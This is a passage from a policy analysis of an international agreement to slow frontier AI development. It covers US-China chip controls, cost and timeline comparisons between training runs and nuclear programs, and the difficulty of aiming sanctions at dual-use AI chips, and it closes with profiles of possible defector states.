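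Evidence since 2025 weighs against Huang's argument that China will stay dependent on American chips. The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips and has held up H200s at the border. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Beijing had signaled it would make companies keep using Huawei's chips and fill the gaps with imports. If China accepts American chips only until it can make its own, the sales give Washington leverage only until then. For the same reason, CNAS (2025) rejects the idea that China will stay "hooked." Huang's argument was stronger before 2019, when Chinese companies had little reason to expect a cutoff.

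Washington has also bargained poorly with its chips. Trump got the October 2025 truce without offering any, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, but six weeks later he approved sales of the H200 chip to China for nothing visible in return. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (Burnham, 2025) attributes the approval to fear of another trade dispute. The November 2026 rule made the opposite mistake by restricting China's access to rented computing power at once, without first offering to hold off if China accepted limits on its models. The United States can still bargain with the licenses it grants under that rule and with the maintenance of foreign chipmaking machines in China.

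AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Washington would allow exports only of chips about as good as China's own and would try to hold the American advantage in computing power steady. This would take customers from Huawei without giving China better technology. But quantity would matter as much as quality, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. The plan also fails if Beijing refuses the chips.

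Amodei's policy is the more convincing of the two as denial. But it gives China little incentive to agree to a slowdown, because it offers no relief from the controls in return for restraint and openly aims to keep the American lead. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject such terms. The policy could still produce narrower agreements that require China to give up little, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei has suggested as a minimum.

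### Beijing's position

Chinese officials describe chip controls, sanctions threats and calls for a slowdown as parts of one American effort to keep China behind. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony". The ministry called the distillation accusations baseless and said that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation, and that nearly 200 American startups wanted to keep their access to Chinese models. It promised "all necessary measures" if the United States seriously harmed Chinese interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

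The ministry's point about a double standard has some merit if American companies do the same thing. Its point about release dates is weak, because two models can come out in the same month even if one was trained using an earlier version of the other.

Beijing responded similarly to Amodei's September essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while asking for restrictions that would slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. The foreign ministry said the calls for a slowdown would hamper global AI governance.

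When the United States restricted access to rented chips in November, China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that violated what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if Washington went on "its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It did not say what the countermeasures would be, but after the events of 2025, American officials have to take such warnings seriously.

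The objection in these statements is to limits that come from the United States alongside restrictions on China, not to limits on AI in principle. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Forlini quotes, says Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, though he thinks an agreement is a long way off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race. By contrast, CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low. Public statements cannot settle this disagreement, because a government would complain about the controls whether or not it wanted a deal.

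If the two governments negotiated a slowdown, China would probably want export controls eased first, and the United States would want to see the slowdown first. In October 2025 they avoided that problem by suspending measures together for a fixed period. An AI truce could pair a year without large training runs with a year of chip deliveries. However, while the United States can restore a tariff within days, it has no easy way to take back chips already in Chinese data centers.

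## What nuclear programs and frontier AI projects cost, and how long they take

A year is a short time in a nuclear weapons program, but a frontier AI developer can release several models in a year, so sanctions would have to work faster against AI than they ever did against nuclear programs. The costs are also very different, and the cost of an AI project depends on whether a state wants to match the best models in the world or only to exceed a limit that others have agreed to.

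### Bombs, laboratories and data centers

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost the United States about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Much of the expense came from building several kinds of enrichment plant at once, because nobody knew which would work.

Later programs were far cheaper. F. W. de Klerk's government put the cost of South Africa's six bombs at about 800 million rand, perhaps $600 million at the exchange rates of the time. Abdul Qadeer Khan said his enrichment laboratory in Pakistan cost $20 million to $25 million a year to run. Khan liked to boast of his thrift, and his figure leaves out the plutonium work, the warheads and the missiles, so the whole program probably cost several times more.

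Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion for the year. A single training run costs much less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive one so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4.

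| | Cost in today's money | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, in total | about $35 billion | up to 0.4% a year |
| South Africa's bombs, in total | perhaps $2–3 billion | around 0.1% a year |
| Khan's laboratory, one year around 1980 | about $85 million | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's computing in 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.16% |
| One-gigawatt data center | $38 billion | 0.12% of US output |
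| Most expensive training run | hundreds of millions of dollars | under 0.01% of US output |

The largest data centers of 2026 each cost roughly as much as the Manhattan Project did, though that is a smaller burden on a much richer country. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it was still the world's largest in November, when Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of its capacity.

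A defector could spend less than a frontier lab does in total, because much of a lab's spending goes to running models for customers. Anthropic expected expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion was for training, according to Epoch AI. A defector that only wanted to build a model could skip most of the rest, though it would have fewer customers to help pay for the model.

### The price of one training run

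A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable example. Anthropic used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

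About 29,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). At those prices the run costs $190 million to $245 million. It would cost more if the developer used its chips less efficiently, which is common in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. At 15 percent of peak speed, the lower estimate rises to about $510 million.

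The final training run is only a small part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The rest went to running experiments, generating training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. If the final run costs $190 million, these shares imply a total computing bill of $0.8 billion to $2 billion.

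The project would also have to pay its staff. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. Including them brings the project's total cost to between $1.2 billion and $3.9 billion. The upper figure is probably too high today, because spending on chips has grown quickly since that study and a government could pay its engineers less than American companies do.

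Rental prices include buildings and electricity, but a state under embargo might have to buy its own chips. At 2025 prices, 29,000 H100s cost about $0.9 billion. They would draw around 41 megawatts, so at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt the whole site would cost about $1.6 billion. If the state paid the same 72 percent premium for its chips that Russia has paid for restricted goods, the total would be about $2.2 billion. Over three years, the site would provide eleven times the chip-hours of the final training run, which is enough for the experiments as well.

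A defector that copied others could spend less. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both sums are far below the cost of South Africa's bombs in today's money. Denain and Wu expected followers, who need fewer experiments, to put a larger share of their budgets into final training runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was close to it, and three companies are too few to test that prediction.

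Many governments could afford these amounts, so an embargo would have to keep most of the 29,000 chips from arriving, not just raise their price.

### How better methods lower the cost

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens by assuming that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as

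*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models shared the same methods and differed mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. They then found that *b* had risen by about 0.297 a year among the best models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

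*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is twice the rate that MIRI's draft cites, but it is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and his coauthors trust the highest estimate least, because they could not explain why the newest family differed so much from the other two.

Anthropic's disclosure supports a fast rate of algorithmic progress, which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits for the modest size of its training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also reports how well Anthropic's models predict text before reinforcement learning. By that measure Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of finished models, according to Radar Digital. The improvement came from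 later stages of training.

Anthropic gains commercially from looking efficient, but the disclosure could also bring it more regulation. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

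backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for agreements that depend on tracking computation (*backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest ones may still have needed more. The reply is fair, but the difference would not matter for long if costs fall sixfold a year.

### A chip embargo after five years

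If a state has the 29,000 chips in the example when an embargo begins, and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year, it will have about 9,500 after five years. What it can do with them depends on how fast methods have improved.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips needed after five years to match today's 10²⁶ model in 100 days | What the remaining chips can do, compared with the full cluster today |
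|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | one-third as much |
| 3 times | 120 | 80 times as much |
| 6 times | 4 | 2,500 times as much |

The figure of four chips is a rough extrapolation from a few years of data on much larger training runs. Ho and his coauthors did not have enough data to test whether methods improve equally fast at every scale, and the rate may differ. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help a great deal in large runs but little in small ones, so a state with few chips would benefit less from them.

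The defector would also need to know the new methods. It could learn many of them from published work while companies elsewhere kept publishing, but members of a regime would restrict that research. If five years of the defector's own work achieved only what the whole field now achieves in 20 months, the computation needed would still fall about 20-fold at the sixfold rate. The surviving chips could then do more than six times as much as the full cluster can today. The research limits in MIRI's draft would therefore help a great deal, but inspectors would find research much harder to check than chips.

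An embargo would also deny the defector better hardware. But the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Over five years, that compounds to less than a factor of four, and better methods could make up the difference within about a year.

A fixed limit on training runs has the same weakness. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the limit in MIRI's draft in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or a little over four at the threefold rate. The coalition would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection.

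### Why the frontier stays expensive

Leading companies use better methods to build stronger models, so their costs keep rising. Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

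If the leaders' computing power grew 2.5-fold each year for five years while the defector's shrank by a fifth each year, the leaders' advantage would grow about 300-fold. Even if both sides knew the same methods, the leaders could apply them on a far greater scale. They could also run many more copies of the finished model, which would matter if AI systems were doing much of the research.

That advantage, like the Western lead that CoCom protected, lasts only while the leaders keep advancing. An embargo is therefore much better at keeping a state behind a moving frontier than at keeping it below a fixed limit for five years.

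### Years for a bomb, months for a model

With almost unlimited money, the United States built a bomb a little under three years after the army took charge of the work in 1942. Poorer states took longer. North Korea tested its first device 20 years after it started its reactor at Yongbyon, and Pakistan worked for more than a decade before it could build a weapon. Much of that time went into producing enough uranium or plutonium, which engineers could speed up only by building more plants.

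A training run takes weeks or months. At the speed assumed above, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days, although very large clusters are harder to use efficiently. Construction can also be quick. According to Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 went from nothing running in February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October.

Building a capable organization takes longer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 was the best public American model on Epoch AI's index. The company could hire from its rivals and buy any chip it could afford, so two or three years is fast for a new project. A defector that already had an experienced lab and a data center might need only months.

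Sanctions have usually needed more time to produce results than a 100-day training run takes. The European oil embargo on Iran, among the faster cases in the nuclear record, took nearly 17 months to contribute to even an interim agreement. In that time, a state with 29,000 chips could complete five such runs in a row.

For sanctions to stop a project by changing its leaders' minds,

*T*(detection) + *T*(agreement) + *T*(harm) < *T*(completion)

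The first three terms are the time the coalition needs to discover the project, agree on a response and cause enough harm. The right side is the time left, which was often five or ten years for a bomb program in its early stages. For a frontier AI project, it might be two years if the coalition noticed the state recruiting engineers and collecting chips, but only three months if inspectors noticed nothing until the training run.

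A completed training run would also be hard to reverse with sanctions. An American aircraft carried away Libya's centrifuges, and inspectors could count Iran's. But a trained model is a file, so a government could hand over one copy and hide another. The coalition could still demand the chips needed to run the model, but the state could use its hidden copy once it obtained more.

The threat of sanctions would therefore have to come early and specify which slow steps would trigger them, such as buying thousands of chips or connecting a large site to the power grid. Freezing a bank's assets after training has begun would mostly serve as a warning to other states considering a similar project.

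### Does a high price deter anyone?

In the inequality for deterrence, the leaders compared sanctions with the value of success but paid nothing for the program itself. With a program cost *K*, they hold back if

*K* + *p* × *h* × *t* > *s* × *V*

The hypothetical sanctions in the first section had an expected cost of 10 percent of one year's national income. A $3.9 billion project would cost Russia about 0.16 percent of its yearly output, which adds almost nothing to the deterrent. It would cost Pakistan about 1 percent, which adds a tenth to the deterrent. It would cost North Korea more than 12.5 percent, so the price of the project would matter more than the sanctions.

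Cost therefore does more to limit which states can try than to deter those that can afford it. Matching OpenAI's spending would take about 2 percent of Russia's economic output every year, a serious sacrifice during a war. China could afford it much more easily.

The nuclear record also suggests that leaders who badly want a technology will accept economic hardship to get it. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that his people would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. He started Pakistan's nuclear weapons program in 1972, after becoming the country's leader. South Africa kept building bombs through its debt crisis of 1985.

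The selection effect applies here too, because leaders who commit $50 billion a year to frontier AI probably expect a great deal from it. Once they have built the data center, they have already spent most of *K*, and stopping would save only the electricity, the salaries and any chips they have not yet bought.

High cost helps the coalition more reliably by making a project visible. A one-gigawatt site uses as much power as a large city and shows up in satellite images, which raises *p*, the chance of sanctions. But the 41-megawatt site in the example could pass for an ordinary factory or commercial data center. As methods improve, the projects the coalition most needs to find will become smaller and cheaper.

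## AI in the civilian economy as an obstacle to targeted sanctions

A data center that could pass for a commercial one is hard to find and hard to sanction, because banks, hospitals and retailers use the same chips. Nuclear suppliers have an easier task because they can refuse to sell the plants that make bomb material and still sell power reactors.

### How suppliers separate nuclear power from the bomb

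A country with a power reactor can buy low-enriched uranium abroad instead of making its own fuel. To get bomb material, it would need its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group insist on international inspections and withhold help with both technologies from countries that might want weapons, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group's guidelines also require buyers to promise not to pass such technology on without the seller's consent.

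Most countries have accepted this arrangement because they give up little by doing so. In 2014 about thirty countries ran power reactors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* listed only twelve with commercial enrichment or reprocessing plants. Most of the others bought enrichment from abroad, where there was spare capacity. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would neither enrich nor reprocess, and its four reactors now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The Congressional Research Service notes that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got the sensitive technology secretly or before the suppliers organized.

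A seller can also abandon the arrangement. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia finalized a nuclear agreement that could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's wider inspections. By the atom count used earlier for Iran, enrichment to 20 percent removes about 965 of the 992 atoms that enrichment to 90 percent would remove. The agreement is expected to take effect this month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), but enrichment must wait for a two-year joint study of whether it is commercially viable. The deal also offers American companies large sales, so commercial interests can weaken controls even on nuclear technology.

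The nearest equivalent in AI to selling reactor fuel but withholding enrichment plants would be to sell access to finished models but withhold the chips. Selling chips for civilian use only is harder, because a chip that runs models can usually help train them too. Reactor fuel must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, while a data center can switch from running models to training them with only a change of software. Nvidia's H20 chip partially separated the two uses, since it was better at running models than at training them. That distinction has weakened because models trained by reinforcement learning spend much of their training time generating answers, which such chips do well.

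### Vaynman and Volpe's two measures

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They assess each technology by its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is low if the two look alike, come from the same factories and are found in the same places, or if a state can quickly convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

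Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements | Combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreement |

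Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. States still let inspectors in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military objection.

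A technology with many uses can be hard to restrict. Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could create "an unacceptable risk" to other American secrets.

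Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to face the same obstacle. Inspectors would need to see inside a system to learn its purpose, and governments would refuse them access because similar algorithms run many other systems.

The study's evidence is thinnest for the dead zone, the category that matters most for AI. It covers 24 technologies over 29 periods, but only five of those periods fall in the dead zone, and one of the five concerns motor vehicles, for which the study records no attempt at an agreement. The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so applying its framework to AI chips goes beyond what was tested, as does applying it to sanctions.

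Still, the two measures fit AI chips well. An H100 in a hospital is identical to one in a frontier lab, and an engineer can switch it between uses in the time it takes to load new software. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) finds the same problem with models, since one that helps to diagnose patients could also sort battlefield casualties. Hickey, who was at OpenAI, thinks the uses of computing power are easier to tell apart than those of data or algorithms, though doing so is still difficult.

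For a coalition, low distinguishability makes it hard to aim sanctions at the forbidden project, and high integration means that a miss hurts many other people. Exemptions would not solve this, because a government can take exempted chips for its project. The project has enough chips if

*S* + *E* ≥ *N*

*S* is the number of chips the project can already use, *E* is the number the coalition lets in for permitted uses, and *N* is the number the project needs. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations needed about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A coalition that exempted 30,000 for hospitals and universities would have let in enough chips for the whole project. If better methods cut the required computation sixfold each year, *N* falls to about 800 after two years. The coalition could then safely exempt fewer than 100 servers for the whole country, even if the project started with no chips.

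### What sanctions would cost the coalition

Nvidia sold $17 billion of products to China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about 13 percent of its revenue. When the United States stopped H20 sales that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and told investors it would lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Its total revenue still grew by more than half in the fiscal year ending January 2026, because other customers wanted almost everything it could make. An embargo would cost a chipmaker much more in a slump, when other buyers would be harder to find.

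Sanctioning a smaller defector would cost the coalition less. If the defector would otherwise have bought 5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 processors, at the $40,000 each in Epoch AI's comparison, the sanctions would block about $12 billion in sales. The coalition's economies could easily absorb that, but the loss would fall on a few companies with good access to their governments. In December 2025 Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from its annual defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against the act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. In a coalition, suppliers in each member country could ask for exemptions, and an exemption in one country would make it harder for the others to refuse their own suppliers.

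Coalition companies may also rely on the defector's AI. Researchers at MIT and the AI company Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but some large companies depend on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

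Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a physical import. Russia was supplying about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors when it invaded Ukraine. Congress did not ban the imports until May 2024, and it allowed waivers until 2028, because new enrichment plants take years to build. A company that uses Qwen could probably switch within weeks or months, at a higher price. But if the defector overtook a coalition that was holding its own models back, companies using the defector's models might have no equally good substitute.

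### Could sanctions single out frontier training?

Frontier training is much more concentrated than the use of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework and reaches a more hopeful conclusion than theirs. It accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from most civilian work because it would need the largest data centers, full of recognizable AI chips. It also argues that no economy depends on superintelligence, since nobody has built it.

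This argument is strong for the largest projects. Few companies can afford a site like Colossus 2, and a coalition could block supplies to such a site without affecting hospitals. Whether the argument helps a regime depends on where members set their compute limit. About 290 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft in 100 days. They would fit in 37 servers and draw about 0.4 megawatts, and many ordinary businesses have that much equipment. Raising the limit a hundredfold would make the smallest forbidden projects a hundred times larger and easier to identify, but it would also permit the runs that MIRI considers dangerous.

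*The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such projects harder to recognize. The argument about dependence could also soon stop holding, because a model slightly above the limit would be useful to businesses as soon as its developer released it, giving them a reason to oppose sanctions.

### Narrower sanctions

**Limits on large clusters.** The coalition could block only large chip purchases, so that clinics, small companies and university departments in the defecting state could still buy chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members would restrict exports of large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that inspectors had not found compliant. Compliant states could buy as many as they wanted. This approach fails if the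 government buys through many small companies and then moves the chips to one site, or trains across several sites.

Inside a regime, the declared facilities that Scher and colleagues propose would make this harder. A defector would not admit the inspectors, but the coalition could make inspection a condition of civilian sales and sell only to data centers that run only AI and are not on military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers both kinds of separation highly feasible within one to two years. Inspectors could then monitor a site's electricity use, or the coalition could shut the site down, without disturbing ordinary computing.

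Soviet rockets offer a precedent for making military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in the 1960s, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American intelligence could distinguish them. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. But the Soviets had changed their rockets for their own reasons, whereas a defector would have to accept separate data centers because the coalition wanted them.

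Checks built into the chips could help where separate buildings do not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that might, for example, stop ordinary chips from training models on dangerous biological data. These devices would disrupt far less civilian work than an embargo, but they would not restrict chips the defector already had.

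**Supervised remote access.** The coalition could keep the chips in its own countries and rent them to the defector's hospitals and businesses, which would spare those users and preserve some of the chipmakers' sales. The supervisor could count chip-hours without reading anyone's data. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 H100-hours, which would have cost $1.9 million at October's rental price. A limit of 69,000 hours a year would hold each customer to a tenth of that run, but ten front companies could each do a tenth and pass the partly trained model to the next. To catch them, the supervisor would have to learn who owned each customer and what it was running. Honest customers would then face the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because a foreign government might see their medical records or trade secrets.

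Even penalties aimed at a single developer, such as freezing its assets and barring it from foreign suppliers, can harm the wider economy if the developer is a large part of it. Sberbank, on which the United States imposed full blocking sanctions in April 2022, is both an AI developer and the bank where many Russians keep their savings. The sanctions did not stop it from releasing GigaChat 4. The United States added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, and a year later the company raised more than $500 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong.

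Both companies had customers and investors whom the penalties did not reach. These sanctions should hurt more if a developer depends on foreign money and has no government ready to replace it. Even then, the government could move the engineers to a company that the coalition had not named. Banks may also refuse business with innocent companies for fear of violating the sanctions by mistake. American sanctions on Iran exempted medicine, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranians had difficulty paying for it because foreign banks were cautious.

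**Bans on importing AI services** don't hurt the coalition's chip exporters or the defector's hospitals. The main cost falls on coalition companies that must pay more for a substitute. The damage to the defector depends on how much it earns from selling AI services abroad, which may be very little. MiniMax, an unusually international Chinese developer, had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, around 70 percent of it from outside mainland China. At that rate, a worldwide ban would have cost it about $50 million a year, roughly a third of what it was spending on research computing. MiniMax's losses already far exceeded its revenue, and it relied on investors to cover them.

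A ban is even weaker against models that anyone can download. The developer earns nothing directly from downloads, so it would lose little, and companies in the coalition could hide their use of a model by modifying and renaming it. Because customs officers cannot stop a file at the border, coalition members would have to check what their own companies were running. This would get harder as the defector's models improved, because companies would have more reason to hide their use.

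## Which states could defect and how exposed they are

How well sanctions would work depends on which state defects. The United Arab Emirates makes no AI chips and relies on American protection. South Korea also relies on American protection, but it makes advanced processors and much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A coalition would need to know how many chips any possible defector already holds, whether it can make more, how far it depends on coalition members for trade and defense, and how it could retaliate.

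### Ten possible defectors

Josh You (2026) estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. At those shares, the United States had the equivalent of about 14 million H100s in May, China had 2 million, and all other countries combined had 3.6 million. The Chinese figure is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

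The fifth column of the table gives Bloomberg's estimates, published by Insurance Journal (2026), of the output each economy would lose in the first year of a war over Taiwan. Sanctions would do much less damage than a war, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the losses from sanctions, but they measure several economies in the same way.

| State | AI chips | Can it make more? | Main dependence | Loss in a Taiwan war | Means of retaliation |
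|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | US approval for up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025; no license needed since July 2026 | no | American chips and troops, Asian oil buyers | no estimate | oil, investment, military bases |
| Saudi Arabia | US approval for up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025; 600,000 chips wanted | no | American chips and arms, Asian oil buyers | no estimate | oil, investment |
| India | about 38,000 in a government pool in 2025 | no advanced plants | imported chips, American customers | 8% | medicines, software services |
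| Russia | 1,500 to 10,000 H100 equivalents | 90 nanometers and older | Chinese goods and oil buyers | no estimate | oil, gas, UN veto |
| Japan | no reliable total | materials and tools; one trial plant for advanced chips | American troops | 14.7% | chip materials and tools |
| South Korea | 260,000 promised by Nvidia in 2025 | yes, processors and memory | American troops, Chinese and American customers | 23% | memory chips |
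| Netherlands | no reliable total | lithography machines, no advanced chip plants | NATO, European trade | 10.9% (EU) | lithography machines and their servicing |
| Taiwan | few compared with its output | yes, most of the world's advanced processors | American arms, imported energy | severe, no figure | processors |
| China | about 2 million H100 equivalents | yes, three to four years behind | foreign tools and memory, export markets | 11% | rare earths, UN veto |
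| United States | about 14 million H100 equivalents | some, but it imports most | Taiwanese and Korean plants | 6.6% | chip designs, the dollar, UN veto |

*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) is the source for the Gulf figures, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) is the source for the end of the UAE's license requirement. A GB300 trains models about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s equal roughly 85,000 H100s.

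The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States all hold chokepoints in chipmaking. China holds one earlier in the supply chain, in rare earths. The two Gulf states, India and Russia hold none. Japan's role is the least well known. An anonymous chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, gives Japanese companies 55 percent of the market for silicon wafers and 70 percent for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits. These figures are rough, but Japan leads in both markets.

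A state that controls a chokepoint still depends on other states for the rest of the supply chain. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, but the light sources come from California and the mirrors from Germany. If the Dutch government defected, it could withhold new machines from other states but could not build a complete one itself. South Korea comes closer to having a whole supply chain, since Samsung makes both processors and memory and already owns EUV machines, but the country would still need Dutch servicing and Japanese chemicals.

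A government may not control a step in the supply chain even if a local company performs it, because the work may take place abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements and record both where suppliers are headquartered and where the work takes place. Swiss companies supply nine of these elements, but only one involves production in Switzerland. A government's control over finished chips on its territory is also limited. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is in other countries. A host government could seize those machines, but it would lose the owner's software, engineers and spare parts.

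### The United States and China against a third state

A coalition that included both the United States and China could put the most pressure on a defector. If the UAE defied it and built frontier AI, the United States could cut off chips, weapons and dollar payments, while China could withhold Huawei's processors and buy oil elsewhere. Neither would need permission from the UN Security Council to restrict its own trade. A Council resolution would oblige every other country to join in, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it. A Russian veto would matter less here than it did for North Korea, because Russia has almost no AI chips to sell.

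A regime that included China would be the hardest for Russia to defy. Russia gets many of its restricted chips through traders in mainland China and Hong Kong, and a Chinese government inside the coalition would have a reason to shut those traders down.

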